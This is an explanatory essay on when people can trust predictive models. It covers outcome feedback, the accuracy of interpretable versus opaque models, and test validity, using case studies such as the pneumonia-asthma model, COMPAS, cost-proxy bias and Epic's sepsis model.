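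Unfaithful reasoning is a particular problem for someone learning when to trust a model. A loan officer may notice that the model is often wrong when its stated reasoning mentions a recent change of job. That observation is useful only if the pattern continues, and the pattern may disappear with the next group of applicants if the stated reasoning is only loosely connected to what drives the predictions.

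### Learning from outcomes

Most experiments give people no chance to learn in this way. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the research that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled, which they count as 74 studies. Only ten included groups that received outcome feedback (the correct answer after each case). The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback.

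Berger and colleagues compared studies with and without feedback, measuring how much better or worse people using AI did than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people received explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, they did better by 0.30, but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. These figures are not comparable with Haag's 0.09, which measures the gain over advice without an explanation.

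The pattern makes sense if explanations help people learn when the model is wrong. A loan officer who sees the model's reasons and later learns who defaulted can discover which reasons tend to accompany mistakes. If she never learns the outcomes, she can judge the reasons only by how convincing they sound.

However, none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn or AI systems whose errors were easier to recognise. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results stayed the same. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences. The favourable estimate also rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

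There is also little evidence on how people change over time. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined this. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual cases, people learned to follow a more accurate AI when the task gave them informative signals, but not otherwise. The quiz teams' error rate on questions they answered with AI fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. But the questions changed between rounds, and the knockout stage removed losing teams, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

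To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. They would then measure how often each group accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice in later cases, once people had had time to learn.

Feedback that shows a model's mistakes may still not be enough to make doctors correct their reliance on it. Vinas and colleagues (2026) found that 223 physicians failed to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. This finding does not refute Berger and colleagues, whose estimate is an average over many tasks.

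A loan officer would have even less feedback to learn from. Borrowers may take years to default, and by then the bank may have replaced the model. She also cannot find out whether the applicants she refuses would have repaid, just as bail judges cannot find out how the defendants they jail would have behaved if released.

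## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

A bank whose loan officers get little help from explanations could replace its opaque model with one they can follow directly. On tabular data, such as borrowers' incomes and debts, the loss of accuracy is often small, but on some datasets it is large. For images and free text, there may be no simple model to switch to. Many people assume that switching to an interpretable model makes predictions worse. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", which Rudin (2025) disputes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

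### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, because post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the models they describe and interpretable models are often just as accurate.

Her first premise is that an explanation must sometimes be wrong if it is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. A user who knows that the imitation is wrong 10% of the time still doesn't know which 10%. Rudin's example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. The news organisation imitated COMPAS with a weighted sum that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, only facts that correlate with it.

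The premise is less convincing for explanations that make narrower claims. For example, "The model would have approved this loan if the applicant had owed $9,000" can be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the figure. Rudin objects that many such explanations leave out too much. In one of her examples, a heat map highlights almost the same parts of a photograph as evidence of a husky and as evidence of a flute.

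She limits the second premise mainly to data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Her team used records going back to the nineteenth century to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, and the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simpler models and point out problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly.

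Rudin also gives practical reasons for the conclusion. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know to allow for it herself. Long forms also make typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are. Neither proposal would stop a hospital from using an opaque model that is more accurate than the interpretable ones, so their effect depends on how common that is. Rudin writes that she has not yet come across a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model.

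### Why a simple model may be as good

Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model *f* of a given type for which

error of *f* ≤ lowest error + *θ*,

where *θ* is a small allowance. If the best model is wrong in 27% of cases and *θ* is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong in at most 28%.

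Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, using loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The table shows four of the seven kinds of model they tried. Each of the last three columns shows how much each model's prediction error rose when the researchers scrambled one fact about the borrowers. A larger increase means the model relies more heavily on that fact.

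| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The differences in accuracy are about the size that testing on different borrowers would produce, but the models rely on quite different facts. The additive model is interpretable. A decision tree with only seven end points was also about 72% accurate, and an algorithm found it in eight seconds. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, because the organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate.

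Models can differ this much partly because facts about a borrower overlap, so a model can use one fact in place of another. This is also why Dawes found that quite different weights gave similar predictions. Another cause is noise, meaning chance in the outcome itself. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job, which no model can predict from his record.

A short calculation shows how noise brings models closer together. Suppose chance reverses the outcome in a share *ρ* of cases. A model that would otherwise be wrong in a share *e* of them is now wrong in

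*e*(1 − *ρ*) + (1 − *e*)*ρ* = *ρ* + *e*(1 − 2*ρ*).

If a complex model would be wrong in 2% of cases without noise and a simple one in 10%, the gap is 8 points. With *ρ* at 30%, the complex model is wrong in 30.8% of cases and the simple one in 34%, so the gap shrinks to 3.2 points.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show that noise also makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Complex models then fit more of the random variation in their training data and do worse on new cases. An analyst who checks for this will choose a simpler type of model. Within a simpler type, a larger share of the possible models perform nearly as well as the best one.

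The argument that a simple model exists also assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, making nearly the same predictions. If so, a large enough region of good complex models must contain some simple ones. The assumption is plausible for tables, where a shallow decision tree can often approximate a deep one. It can fail for other data, and a bank cannot tell in advance from the theory whether it holds for its own records. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) suggests trying several very different standard methods, which is easy to do, and searching for an interpretable model that matches them if they all do about equally well.

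### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) tell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.)

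Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated them as outpatients because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the intensive care that lowered their risk.

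Testing accuracy on held-out data (cases set aside while the model is built) would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those cases had also received intensive care. The rule would have made the model look more accurate. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a risk below 10%, 15 more of every 100 asthmatic patients will die. Caruana (2022), in slides titled *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under their usual care, but a doctor choosing a treatment has to know what would happen without it.

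The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to correct that pattern, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed correcting. They chose logistic regression, which let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a *generalized additive model*, or GAM. Logistic regression adds up a straight-line effect for each fact, whereas a GAM allows each effect to follow a curve:

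log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

A doctor can look at each curve separately. A version called GA2M adds terms for a few pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The table gives each method's AUC for predicting pneumonia deaths and for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
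| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The interpretable GA2M did at least as well as the opaque models on both tasks, except that it was negligibly worse on readmission. The table doesn't include neural networks, but in the 1990s they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which would put them roughly level with GA2M.

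The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because such patients get treatment earlier or more aggressively. Caruana says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract published by AAAS, that his team believes the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable rules did not include it.

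Someone could have found the asthma problem in the network by comparing its predictions for two patients who were identical except for asthma. But they would have had to suspect asthma first, whereas a doctor can look through all of the GAM's graphs for any that seem wrong.

Correcting the pattern is harder than seeing it. Setting the asthma term to zero assumes that asthma has no effect on risk, which is still an underestimate if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The records offer little help in finding the right value because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. If the researchers instead removed asthma from the data and rebuilt the model, it might learn part of the same pattern from related facts such as wheezing.

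### COMPAS and three rules

COMPAS is a popular test case because so much goes into it. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses answers to 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents have ever been in jail, and gives a risk score from 1 to 10. Rudin compares it with this list of rules for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
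2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

The analyst chooses *λ*, the penalty for each added rule. If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

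The list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. Neither predicts very well. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* cites a study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, compared with 62% for people recruited online who read short descriptions of the defendants.

The match shows that courts gained little or no accuracy from the secrecy and the long questionnaire. It is weaker evidence about complex models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. She reports that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict rearrest about equally well across many types of crime, which is better evidence on that point. The comparison with COMPAS also reduces its output to a yes-or-no answer, so a court that wants to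 separate moderate risks from very high ones would need a longer list.

### What interpretability costs on tables

Individual successes may be unrepresentative, so a broad comparison is more informative. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison across nearly 100 datasets, on subjects such as bankruptcy, medical diagnosis and pricing. It reports that for almost 70% of the datasets, a more explainable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy".

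The study's detailed results are less favourable to interpretable models. The best opaque model scored higher than the best interpretable one on 69% of the 90 datasets. The two figures are compatible only if "without sacrificing accuracy" allows for small losses, and they are so similar that the popular account may have the result backwards. The opaque models' lead was small on most datasets but very large on a few, and the interpretable models were far ahead on a few others.

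Interpretable models lost the most accuracy on datasets where a weighted sum could not separate the two outcomes well and relatively little of the data was irrelevant. The second property fits the theory that noise makes models more similar in accuracy. These findings are tentative because the researchers tested many properties on only 90 datasets, and some would probably look important by chance.

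The size of the loss also depends on which models count as interpretable. The study's interpretable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven parts. It left out GAMs, which need only one curve to capture the risk from body temperature, which is dangerous at both extremes. Logistic regression cannot capture that risk with a single weight. The study also left out boosted trees from its opaque models. These add up the predictions of many small decision trees and are among the strongest methods for data in tables.

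Recent work suggests that the loss in accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but adds that boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on such data. A GAM that matches a neural network may therefore still be less accurate than the best opaque model. In *XNNTab* (2025), a new interpretable neural network beat the older interpretable models on nearly every dataset. It matched the opaque models on some datasets and did slightly worse on another. Its developers ran the comparison, and they may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

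Some models that count as interpretable are hard to read. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, although usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. Koike (2026) objects in *BAM* that the surfaces GA2Ms fit to pairs of facts are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. He restricted the surfaces to simple shapes. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as a standard GAM and came close to the accuracy of GA2Ms, so making the surfaces easier to read apparently reduced accuracy slightly.

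The bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang illustrates what a small loss of accuracy means in practice. The misconduct rate was 0.4 percentage points lower under the machine-learning model than under the simple points system. With about 830 of every 1,000 defendants released, that is roughly three fewer cases per 1,000 defendants.

### Images and free text

Complex neural networks dominate the analysis of images and language. In her 2025 essay, Rudin attributes this to the lack of noise in such data. If a photograph contains a chair, "chair" is the right label, so a more complex model can be more accurate. She writes that such networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that they cannot do so.

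Noise cannot be the whole explanation. Elections and oil prices are among the noisiest outcomes, yet language models now compete with skilled human forecasters at predicting them. Language models can use news articles as input, and a short formula cannot. A simple rule needs inputs that are each meaningful on their own, and the brightness of one pixel in a mammogram has almost no meaning by itself.

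People can supply such facts, as the doctors who rated biopsies in the Hodgkin's disease study did. If software rates the features instead, people can still read the formula that combines the ratings, but they cannot follow how the software produced each rating. Rudin thinks that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having the models compare new images with earlier cases. A radiologist could then look at those cases, though she still might not know why the network matched them to the new image. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that an opaque model may be the only feasible option for tasks such as facial recognition and for tools such as ChatGPT.

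### Misreading a readable model

People can draw wrong conclusions even from a model they can read in full. Rudin's three rules predict arrest for a man with five earlier offences whether he is 19 or 40, because his record is enough under the third rule. But at 19 he also meets the first rule's condition, so a reader may think the prediction depends on his age and sex. *No silver bullet* argues more generally that people cannot reliably find correct explanations without unnecessary conditions just by inspecting an interpretable model. Software can find such explanations quickly for decision trees and rule lists.

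Readers may also mistake a model's rules for causes. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules from tables, warns that such rules may reflect bias or measurement errors. A banker who read only the additive FICO model might conclude that the share of credit in use has nothing to do with default, but the logistic regression relied on it more than on either of the other two facts in the table. Seeing a model's formula also does not always improve its users' decisions, as the experiment with New York apartments found.

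### When the gap is real

Where an opaque model really is more accurate, someone bears the cost of refusing it. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable methods, considers a hypothetical choice between two models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements and has a sensitivity of 75%. The other combines hundreds in ways nobody can fully interpret, and its sensitivity is 85%. For every 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the opaque model would warn doctors about 100 more. (The comparison assumes similar numbers of false alarms, since the simpler model could also catch more cases with a lower cut-off.)

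*Stop comparing spells* replies that such gaps often exist because developers have put too little work into the interpretable alternative. That is a good reason to fund the work, but a hospital choosing a system this year is limited to existing models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view of Watson and co-authors that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

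However, the model with the best test score may not produce the best outcomes. The asthma pattern would have raised a model's score while making its advice more dangerous. Nobody knows how much of the neural network's lead in the 1990s, 0.86 against 0.77, came from such patterns. A hospital could remove the patterns it has found from both models and compare them again, but any it hasn't found would remain.

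## Whether tested accuracy justifies relying on an opaque model

A hospital that uses the more accurate of two models, although nobody can follow how it works, relies on test results in place of understanding. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. People may rely on a reliable source without knowing how it works.
2. Testing can show that a model is reliable.
3. Reliability shown in tests holds for the case at hand.

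If all three premises are true, a doctor may rely on a well-tested model for the patient in front of her, however opaque it is. Hardly anyone rejects the first premise outright, since people take painkillers and use thermometers without understanding them. The best-known failures of medical models came from tests that measured the wrong thing, or from good test results that did not hold in later use.

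### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on much that they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate what load it will bear, so their explanations are good evidence that it is safe. Medical theories are much less dependable. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. Doctors also had a plausible reason to think that large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin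 A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took them got more cancer than those who did not. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

How strongly the comparison with drugs supports opaque models depends on how the models were tested. A randomised trial shows whether patients who take a drug do better than similar patients who don't. Most tests of models use past records and show only whether the predictions matched what happened. For equally good evidence, a model would need a randomised trial in which doctors used it for some patients and not for others.

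London wants hospitals to use each model only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare models with usual care and measure what happens to patients. Few models meet that standard, so his argument supports using fewer of them than the phrase "lethal prejudice" might suggest.

### Reliability without transparency

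Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base their defence of relying on opaque algorithms on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. In their example, a hospital uses a system called dose-AI to calculate chemotherapy doses. On this view, because dose-AI is reliable, the staff are justified in believing that the doses it calculates are right.

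They list four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. Developers can check its results against known solutions and experimental data, vary the model's assumptions to see whether the results hold, look at how well earlier systems of the kind have worked, and ask experts to judge it. Expert judgement rules out some systems that would pass a simple accuracy test. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of software that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if the software did well on a test, it would not count as reliable on this account, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

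Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can provide the missing trust. If a second algorithm explains the first, users need a reason to believe the second one, which is often just as opaque. This is a good objection to heat maps and similar methods, but it does not apply to a model that people can read directly, such as Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest, which needs no second algorithm. Interpretable models often lose little accuracy on tabular data, which weakens Durán and Jongsma's worry that such models might defeat the purpose of using AI.

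They conclude, more modestly than the title suggests, that a doctor may be justified in believing a prediction but not in acting on it. For example, an algorithm might detect a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and give safety as their reason.

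*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl et al., 2021) replies that in medicine the line between justified belief and justified action is not always clear. One difficulty is that nobody can say whether a model is reliable enough without knowing its use. A system that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to decide which scan a radiologist reads first, but not to set a dose of chemotherapy.

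### Trusting a model and trusting an expert

Patients rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and so do other experts. A family doctor who receives a pathologist's report seldom looks at the slide and might not know what to look for.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing other people. David Hume thought we need experience of how often what people tell us proves true, while Thomas Reid thought we may believe them unless we have a reason to doubt them. Reid's view is harder to extend to models, because people usually try to tell the truth and can face consequences if they don't, and neither is true of a risk score. A model therefore needs a record of accuracy before we rely on it, but that record is easier to get for a model than for a person. A hospital can run a model on thousands of old cases and count its errors, whereas few hospitals know how often a particular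 pathologist is right.

The pathologist has an advantage over the model when someone questions her. The computer scientist William Swartout wrote in 1983 that a physician who consults an expert can ask whether the expert considered some factor, or how much a finding affected the expert's conclusion. Suppose the pathologist reports that a growth is harmless, and the family doctor mentions that the patient had radiotherapy as a child. She might look at the slide again, order another test, or admit that she has seen very few such cases. The doctor can learn about both the patient and the limits of the pathologist's experience.

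She only has to reconsider the case with the new fact in mind. She does not have to describe accurately how she reached her first answer, which people often cannot do. Most predictive models have a fixed list of inputs, so they cannot take the new fact into account. A language model can, but its reply may be less independent than it seems. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI tended to repeat the diagnoses physicians had given it.

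Experts also make different mistakes from one another, so if one pathologist tends to miss a rare cancer, a colleague may catch it. If 700 hospitals use the same model, they may all miss the same cancer, and a patient who seeks a second opinion at another of those hospitals may get the same wrong diagnosis.

Durán and Jongsma compare models with MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without being able to explain them fully. But physicists can explain a scanner and predict from theory when it will fail, for example near certain metal implants. Nobody has a comparable theory of a large neural network, so its users have to discover its limits by testing.

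### How much a test can establish

A model that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some later. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. A model that makes no mistakes on 3,000 patients therefore probably has an error rate below 0.1%. But if only 30 of those patients had a rare condition, its error rate for patients with that condition could still be as high as 10%.

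A model's average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy for a particular group. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 900 patients and 45% of another 100, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor whose patient belongs to the smaller group should use the 45% figure, but she will have it only if someone tested that group separately. Understanding the model might help people decide which groups to test.

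Any test result also comes from past cases. Recht says explicitly that his argument for statistical rules holds only if the future is similar to the past. A hospital has to ask whether its patients resemble those in the test, and whether they will continue to do so.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

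The cause was a difference in spending between equally sick people. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care. One gets all of it. The other gets only $7,000 worth because she lives far from a clinic and cannot easily take time off work. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the first patient as needier, although both are equally sick. In the study, Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

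An explanation of each score would probably not have exposed the problem. It might have listed earlier hospital visits, prescriptions and diagnoses, which are all sensible reasons to expect high costs. Publishing the whole formula might not have helped much either, because the fault was in what it predicted. Monitoring that only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have made matters worse, because the predictions would have kept coming true.

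Obermeyer and colleagues caught the bias with a better test, comparing the scores with patients' chronic illnesses. They could do this without knowing how the algorithm worked. When they worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. These results describe the algorithm as it was then, but the same mistake is possible whenever the outcome that matters is hard to measure.

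Sepsis, for example, has no single definitive test, so researchers identify it from combinations of events in patients' records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's predictions with three official definitions in 198,494 hospital visits. The same predictions had an AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, of 0.94 under a definition used to grade hospitals, 0.89 under one common in research and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics. A claim that the model is reliable is therefore incomplete without the definition, and a high score under one definition does not show that the model finds the patients who most need treatment.

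### The sepsis model that did not transfer

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of a model made by Epic Systems, a company that makes software for hospital records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of that version on their own patients. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites a sensitivity of 33% in admitted patients, which means the model missed two out of three patients with sepsis. Of the patients the model flagged, 12% had sepsis.

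*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUCs of the sepsis model's first version in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the poor results. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's alert may only reflect her suspicion. If a test counts this alert as a successful prediction, the model will look better than it is, because the doctor learns nothing new from it. Another possible reason is that the outcome labels used to judge the model did not come from clinical criteria, so the model may have learned to predict something other than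 sepsis as doctors understand it.

The first version of Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, so it was opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. If Epic had published the formula, a doctor might well have questioned its use of antibiotics as a predictor. But the formula would not have shown a hospital how many of its own patients the model would miss. To find that out, the hospital needed to test the model on local patients, which it could have done before any doctor received an alert. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without local testing.

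Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to follow than a weighted sum, and each hospital system can adjust it to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table shows its results when each system set the cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

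| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version's AUCs were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and did worse than the second at every site. The more complex model was also more reliable in this case, but the developer had also corrected known faults and allowed for local adjustment, so complexity may not explain the improvement.

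The new model's performance still varies between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but more false alarms per true case than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) attributes such differences to the hospitals' patients, practices and data quality. Unlike a drug's chemistry, a model's inputs can change from one hospital to another, because they depend on what staff measure and how promptly they record it.

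The figures in the table also leave out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count was not yet available. They therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour, about 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

It is less clear whether the new model's predictions add to what doctors already suspect. Wong and colleagues found that its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues found a similarly small drop for antibiotics and cultures, but their AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect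 sepsis. The model's precision rose in that comparison, so the mix of patients may have been different.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### When patients change

A model can pass a local test and later become less accurate because of distribution shift. The effect depends on what has changed.

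Sometimes a disease just becomes more or less common. Suppose the share of patients who have it falls from 10% to 5%, while sick people and healthy people each look the same as before. The model will still rank patients equally well, but its stated risks will be too high. The correct risk for each patient follows from

new odds = stated odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

A stated risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the base rate drops from 10% to 5%, multiplying those odds by (5/95)/(10/90), or about 0.47, gives odds of 1.9 to 1, which is a risk of about 65%. A hospital that knows the new base rate can make this correction without understanding the model.

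A change in what the signs indicate is harder to correct. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because the pandemic had caused spurious alerts. Many new patients had fevers from Covid-19 rather than from bacterial infections, so a fever was less likely to indicate a bacterial infection than it had been in the older records.

No test before adoption can rule out such changes, but testing a model on patients from a later period than those used to build it gives some reassurance. Dutta and colleagues' model was trained on records from early 2023, and its accuracy showed no detectable decline from week to week between March and August 2024. That period is too short to show how accurate the model will be over several years.

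Continued monitoring can reveal a drop in accuracy, but it can be slow. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's alerts are normally right, and the share falls to 15%. Among 100 alerts, chance alone can easily move the share by eight percentage points in either direction, so the decline would be hard to notice. With 400 alerts, the margin shrinks to about four points, and the decline starts to be detectable. A hospital with 100 alerts a month would need about four months to collect that many. Monitoring the inputs could give an earlier warning, for example if the share of patients with fever suddenly doubled, but not every change in the inputs makes a model less accurate.

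Users may not notice the decline. In a 2024 experiment that Buijsman describes, Nicolas Spatola had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that later became less accurate. People who saw only its answers kept relying on it as much as before. Those who also saw explanations had relied on it less from the start, and Spatola concluded that answers without explanations made people less vigilant. Explanations might therefore help users notice when an ageing model becomes less accurate, though they may help less with sepsis predictions, which are harder to check than puzzles.

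### Predictions that change the outcome

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records arose because doctors' treatment had changed the outcomes before anyone built a model. Doctors can also change outcomes by acting on a model's predictions.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. With full treatment, 60 patients in group A and 30 in group B would survive. A model correctly predicts a 60% chance of survival for patients in group A and a 30% chance for those in group B. The hospital then withdraws life support from anyone whose predicted chance is below 40%, and everyone in group B dies.

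| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors in group B | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Right, if the model predicts that A survives and B dies | 65% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Thirty more people have died, and both measures of accuracy have improved because the prediction is self-fulfilling. One physician's predictions of typhoid came true in the same way, because he spread the disease while checking his patients' tongues for it.

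A calibration check would at first show a problem, because the model predicted a 30% chance of survival for group B and nobody in the group survived. But people usually correct poor calibration by updating the model with recent data. The updated model would give group B no chance of survival, and every later death would match that prediction, so monitoring accuracy would never again reveal the harm.

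An explanation would help little, because Group B did have a worse outlook and the explanation might give good medical reasons for it. A silent test, in which the model makes predictions that nobody sees, would measure its accuracy fairly but would not show what happens when doctors act on the predictions. To find that out, the hospital would have to compare survival between patients whose doctors see the predictions and similar patients whose doctors don't. London recommends this kind of trial.

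A useful model can also seem inaccurate because people act on its predictions. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm.

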